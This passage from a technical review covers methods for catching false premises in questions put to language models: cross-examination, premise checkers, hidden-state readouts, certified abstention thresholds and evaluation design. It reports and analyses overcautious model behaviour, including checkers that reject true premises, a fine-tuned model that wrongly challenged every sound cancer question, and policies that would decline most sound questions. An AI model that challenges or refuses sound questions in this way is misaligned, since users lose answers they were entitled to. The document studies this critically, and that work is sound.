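A program can also look for contradictions among the model's own answers. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) borrows this idea from courtrooms. One language model, the examiner, spends several turns questioning the model that made a claim and checks whether any answers conflict with that claim. The method assumes that a false claim will probably conflict with the model's other answers.

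Suppose the model has answered that the canal between the Danube and the Volga opened in 1952. The examiner then asks which rivers the canal that opened in 1952 connects, and the model replies "the Volga and the Don", which conflicts with its first answer. Sampling more answers to the original question might never have revealed the conflict, because that question assumes that a canal connects the Danube and the Volga. The examiner's question doesn't assume this, so the model can answer with facts about the real canal.

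Cross-examination fails if the model repeats the misconception consistently. A model that has wrongly learned that the Danube is Europe's busiest waterway may give that answer however the examiner phrases the question. A contradiction also doesn't show which of the two statements is wrong. If the examiner checks only the answer's claims, it will miss a premise that none of them contains, so its instructions should cover the question as well.

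Cohen and colleagues report a large improvement in detecting errors in factual question answering. There is less evidence that their method works on false-premise questions, because its favourable TruthfulQA results depend on labels that are probably faulty.

### Better on false premises, worse on sound questions

A premise check can also reject a premise that is true. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) measures both kinds of error on the test sets (QA)², CREPE, Syn-QA² and *Cancer-Myth*. It tests Gemini 3 Flash and four open models of around 8 billion parameters with several methods and different amounts of evidence.

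A judge model, also Gemini 3 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 5. On false-premise questions, 5 meant a clear and well-explained correction. On sound questions, 5 meant that the answer didn't challenge the question at all, and 1 meant that it wrongly called a premise false. In almost all settings, methods that scored higher on false-premise questions scored lower on sound ones.

The next table shows this for Gemini 3 Flash on *Cancer-Myth* without outside evidence. The averages follow from the published distribution of scores. The last column assumes that 13% of questions have a false premise.

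| Method | False-premise questions | Sound questions | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Direct answer | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Extract and check premises | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| Ask whether any premise is false | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

PreWoMe, a 2023 method, extracts a question's premises and then has the model write feedback on the question and a plan for answering it. A program produced the tuned prompts by repeatedly rewriting the instructions and keeping the versions that scored best.

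Wang and colleagues conclude that direct answering works best at a realistic share of false premises, but the prompt tuned on both kinds of question matches it there and also ties with it on average across all four evidence settings. Tuning the same prompt on false-premise questions alone lowered performance on sound questions by more than two points, so the trade-off partly reflects what the developers optimised for.

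There are other exceptions. When Gemma, one of the small models, answered Syn-QA² questions without evidence, PreWoMe scored higher than direct answering on both false-premise questions (3.46 against 3.05) and sound ones (3.70 against 3.08). On CREPE, PreWoMe barely helped Gemini with false-premise questions, raising the share of answers with the top score from 70% under direct answering to 71%. On sound questions, that share fell from 100% to 95%.

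Fine-tuning produced the most extreme result. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on false-premise questions from *Cancer-Myth* and sound questions from ARC-DA, a set unrelated to cancer. Without retrieved passages, the model then corrected 89% of the false premises well or very well, but it also wrongly challenged all the sound cancer questions, probably because it had learned to challenge questions about cancer. When both kinds of question came from CREPE, fine-tuning didn't cause this problem, but it didn't improve the handling of false premises either.

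### Why the checks reject true premises

To find the weak step, Wang and colleagues skipped extraction and gave the checkers presuppositions already written out. The table shows the percentage of these presuppositions each checker judged correctly.

| Checker and evidence | Syn-QA², false | Syn-QA², true | *Cancer-Myth*, false | *Cancer-Myth*, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 92.3 | 74.0 | 93 | 32.8 |
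| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 93.7 | 76.3 | 96 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four passages | 95.0 | 67.7 | 95 | 26.7 |
| The same, with reasoning | 95.7 | 53.0 | 96 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, four passages | 95.0 | 44.3 | 94 | 42.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B, none | 96.3 | 15.0 | 100 | 17.2 |

High scores on false presuppositions mean little by themselves, because a checker that rejected every presupposition would score 100% on them, and OLMo comes close to doing that. With web search, Gemini averages 85% across true and false presuppositions on Syn-QA² but only about 64% on *Cancer-Myth*, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning made Gemini reject more true presuppositions, and web search was barely better than its own memory.

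Part of the problem may be that the prompt allows only "true" or "false". A checker that finds no evidence must still choose one, and Wang and colleagues observe that it tends to reject what it can't prove. The study didn't test a third verdict for unsettled premises, but one might help, especially if the checker, like some claim labellers, rejected a statement only when the evidence contradicted it.

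Some of the "true" presuppositions in *Cancer-Myth* are also doubtful. One of the researchers wrote them out from questions already labelled sound, without checking whether each was medically correct. In one question, an oncologist has advised a pregnant woman with breast cancer to end the pregnancy. The recorded presupposition is that ending the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. This may accurately report one doctor's advice, but it is questionable as a general statement, so a checker that rejects it isn't clearly wrong. The 31% figure may therefore make Gemini look worse than it is.

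The final answers raised false alarms less often than the checker did. With web search, the extract-and-check method challenged 37% of the sound cancer questions, although the checker rejected 69% of the prepared true presuppositions. Perhaps the premises that Gemini extracted were easier to confirm than the prepared ones, or the answering step did not use some of the verdicts.

### The 13% share and the cost of each error

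The weighted score in the first table is

$$V=\pi V_F+(1-\pi)V_S,$$

where $V_F$ and $V_S$ are the average scores on false-premise and sound questions, and $\pi$ is the share of questions with a false premise. Wang and colleagues set $\pi=0.13$ after labelling 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

That estimate is rough. With 100 questions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 21%. The annotators disagreed on about 15 of the 100, more than the 13 they counted as having a false premise. They also left out questions they couldn't judge without specialist knowledge, and false premises may be more common among those. Earlier studies found false premises in 21% of search queries and 25% of the questions in CREPE. Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in medicine and law, where users often know little about the subject.

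The formula also treats a point lost on a sound question as exactly as bad as a point lost on a false-premise question. If a lost point costs $C_F$ on false-premise questions and $C_S$ on sound ones, a premise check is worthwhile when

$$\frac{C_F}{C_S}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{points lost on sound questions}}{\text{points gained on false-premise questions}}.$$

Compared with direct answering, PreWoMe gained 2.33 points on false-premise questions in the first table and lost 1.36 on sound ones. If 13% of questions have a false premise, PreWoMe is worthwhile when a point on a false-premise question matters at least 3.9 times as much as a point on a sound one. For the plain extract-and-check method, the ratio must be at least 6.8. If points on both kinds of question mattered equally, PreWoMe would be worthwhile only if more than 37% of questions had a false premise.

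Whether a ratio of four is realistic depends on the use. A model that wrongly disputes a question about canals does little harm, while one that accepts a false belief about a cancer treatment could do serious harm. But wrongly disputing a question can be dangerous too, for instance if a model tells a patient that a doctor's sound advice is a myth.

The study shows how often a model using each method challenges sound questions, but not how often it answers them correctly. A wrong answer to a sound question can still earn a 5, because the judge considers only whether the answer challenged the question. A method that made a model more careful about facts in general would not score higher for it.

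### Letting hidden states decide when to challenge

The previous section described a readout of the model's hidden states that detected false premises better than anything in the model's output text. Wagner used such a readout to decide which questions the model should challenge. The test covered 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE, none of which had been used to train the readout.

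Llama-3.1-8B responded to each question under an ordinary prompt and under one that also told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Under the ordinary prompt, it explicitly contested none of the false premises. Under the second prompt, it contested 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one reply, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, was an antibiotic.

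Wagner then used the second prompt only for the 35% of questions that the readout ranked as most suspicious. Llama contested 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. When the program picked the same number of questions at random, the figures were 26% and 20%, so the improvement came from using the readout to choose the questions. Qwen2.5-7B was even less selective when told to challenge every question, contesting 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions. With the readout, its figures were 41% and 16%.

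Half of the test questions had a false premise. The next table applies Llama's rates to 1,000 questions, of which 130 (13%) have one. Precision is the share of challenged questions that have a false premise.

| | Always prompted to challenge | Readout decides |
|---|---|---|
| False premises contested, of 130 | 96 | 55 |
| Sound questions contested, of 870 | 496 | 122 |
| Precision | 0.16 | 0.31 |
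| Cost ratio needed to beat never challenging | 5.2 | 2.2 |

Precision almost doubles, but the system still contests more than two sound questions for every false premise it catches. The last row uses the cost formula above but counts errors instead of points. Because the sample has only 120 sound questions, the true rate of wrongful challenges could be between about 9% and 22%, which would put precision from 0.41 down to 0.22.

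Wagner writes that the readout roughly triples precision, but the published rates don't support this at any share of false premises. In the balanced test, precision rose from 0.56 to 0.75. The relative gain grows as false premises become rarer, but its limit is $(42/14)/(74/57)\approx2.3$ for Llama and about 2.6 for Qwen. The claim of tripling may come from the ratio of 42% to 14%, which compares two rates under the same policy instead of precision before and after the readout.

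Contesting a false premise helps only if the correction is right. For the runs in which the models were always instructed to challenge false premises, Wagner used an NLI model to compare the replies with CREPE's reference corrections. By this measure, Llama correctly challenged the premise in 47% of the false-premise questions and Qwen in 61%. Of the replies in which Llama explicitly contested the premise, 53% matched the reference. Some of the rest were confident but wrong corrections, and others were probably paraphrases that the NLI model missed.

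If the 53% rate also held for questions selected using the readout, only about 29 of the 55 contested false premises in the table would get a confirmed correction, compared with 122 wrongful challenges. A wrong correction is a false claim, so the system should score the claims in its corrections like any others.

### One threshold for the question, one for the answer

An answer can fail because the question had no valid answer or because the model got an answerable question wrong. Wagner's second proposal treats these failures separately, with a score $s_A$ for whether the question is answerable and a score $s_C$ for confidence in the answer. The system answers only if

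$$s_A\ge\tau_A\quad\text{and}\quad s_C\ge\tau_C.$$

Each kind of failure has its own limit. In the main test, the system was allowed to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model got wrong, which is a very loose limit. Wagner required 90% confidence that both limits held.

The procedure trains the scores and chooses the thresholds on one part of the data. It then freezes them and counts two kinds of error on a second part: accepted unanswerable questions and accepted wrong answers. An exact binomial formula turns the counts into upper bounds on the error rates, and the policy gets a certificate if both bounds are within the limits. The procedure uses a third part to measure how many correct answers the policy still accepts. For example, the policy for Llama-3.1-8B accepted none of 41 unanswerable questions on the second part.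 The upper bound is the error rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 41 questions, or $1-0.05^{1/41}\approx0.07$. The policy also accepted 3 of the 18 wrong answers, which gives an upper bound of 0.38.

Coverage is the share of the model's correct answers that the system lets through. For Llama, it was 0.75 with two thresholds and 0.31 with a threshold on confidence alone. A single score learned from both signals reached 0.81, but it doesn't show which of the two problems made the system abstain.

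These figures come from only 16 correct answers, of which the policies let through 12, 5 and 13. Wagner also repeated the whole procedure with 100 random divisions of the data. The two-threshold policy for Llama earned a certificate in 68 of them, with an average coverage of 0.59, so 0.75 was a fairly lucky result. For three other models, certificates were issued in only 18 to 32 of the 100 divisions. (For Qwen2.5-14B, the text says that only the two-threshold policy earned a certificate in the main test, but the tables show one for the answerability threshold alone too.)

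The test used SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions are easy to recognise from their vocabulary and mostly don't have false premises. On CREPE, Wagner tested a threshold for the question alone, requiring that the system answer at most 15% of false-premise questions. Llama met this limit in the final test, answering 7 of 91, but it answered only 25% of the sound questions. At these rates, if 130 of 1,000 questions had false premises, the system would answer about 10 of those and 218 sound questions. It would decline more than 650 sound questions, which few users would accept.

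### Calibrating the check and training the model

Wagner's certificates limit the error rate of a premise check, but they don't turn its scores into calibrated probabilities. Few studies seem to fit a calibrator to premise scores. The methods for calibrating claim scores would also apply to premises, with labelled presuppositions instead of labelled claims.

Calibration wouldn't be enough, however. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for testing the work of AI agents step by step, includes a small example in which a verifier's scores are calibrated but rejecting low scores still produces more false alarms than intended. The same can happen with premises. Suppose a checker gives 700 of 1,000 questions a 97% chance of being sound and the other 300 a 64% chance, and both figures are accurate. A system that corrects a question only when its premise is more likely false than true will never correct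 anything. If it instead challenges every question below 90%, it catches 109 of the 130 false premises but also challenges 191 sound questions. Calibrated scores let the developer calculate these error rates in advance, but the rates may still be too high.

Training can reduce both kinds of error at once. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to examine a question's premise before answering. A program described a detail in a photograph, then wrote one question that stated the detail correctly and another that didn't. The model was trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the right format, the right answer and reasoning that another model rated as coherent.

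After training, the model was right about 86.2% of the questions it labeled false-premise, up from 84.0%, and 74.9% of those it labeled sound, up from 70.9%. Li and colleagues also report what seems to be overall accuracy, which rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. If so, the three figures imply that half of the questions had false premises, that the trained model detected about 70% of these, up from 64%, and that it wrongly challenged about 11% of sound questions, down from 12%.

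The gain is small but involves no trade-off. The task is easier than checking medical facts because the evidence is in the picture. The training and test questions came from the same automatic process, so results might differ on real users' questions.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a related problem, mathematics questions with a missing premise. Such a question may contain no false assumption but lack a number needed to solve it, so the model has to ask for the number, give a conditional answer or abstain. The training data includes ordinary solvable problems, and the tests include standard mathematics benchmarks, which can show whether a model has become too cautious.

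### Testing a deployed system

A test of a deployed system should start with a random sample of its users' questions. If 13% have false premises, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 130 such questions, enough to estimate the share to within about two percentage points. Two people should label each question's premises independently, and specialists should label medical and legal questions. The analyst should report disputed questions as a separate group, because forcing a label on them can change the estimated share considerably.

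The sample should include requests that aren't phrased as questions. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) puts 300 false premises into ordinary tasks, such as summarising the educational philosophy of Stanford's president, Elon Musk. Another task is to compare Gemini 4.5 with GPT-6.5. The premise that both models exist could become true, so premise labels need a date, as claim labels do.

If 130 false-premise questions are too few, the analyst can add more, preferably from the same users and on the same topics. Otherwise the system may seem to recognise false premises when it only recognises where the questions came from, as the fine-tuned model did with cancer questions. The analyst should use the added questions only to estimate error rates on false premises, not to estimate how common false premises are.

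For each question, graders then record one of these outcomes:

| System's response | Sound question | False-premise question |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | Correct or wrong answer | Accepts the false premise |
| Challenges the premise | Wrongful correction | Right or wrong correction |
| Abstains | Lost answer | Avoids the error but doesn't explain it |

Graders have to read the replies, because searching for refusal phrases would miss many corrections. Du and Hu found no plain refusals in the replies to the 50 impossible tasks they examined in each of their tests, although some replies mentioned that the task was invalid.

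The report should give every rate separately for the two kinds of question, with the number of questions used to calculate it. It should do the same for the claims' ECE and Brier score. Fact-checkers should label a claim false, not undecided, if it depends on a false premise.

An overall score comes last. Let $e_F$ and $e_S$ be the error rates on false-premise and sound questions, and $C_F$ and $C_S$ now the costs of one error of each kind. The expected cost per question is

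$$\pi\,e_F\,C_F+(1-\pi)\,e_S\,C_S.$$

The analyst should calculate this for the measured share and both ends of its uncertainty range, using several ratios of error severity. Repeating the calculation for the system without a premise check shows whether the check is worth having. If errors on the same kind of question differ greatly in severity, each should have its own term.

The developer must set the prompts and thresholds using other questions before running this test. To show with 95% confidence that the system accepts fewer than 5% of false premises, the developer must test it on at least 59 of them if it accepts none, and on more if it accepts a few. A new model, search tool or premise prompt can change all of these rates, so the developer should run a new test after each change.
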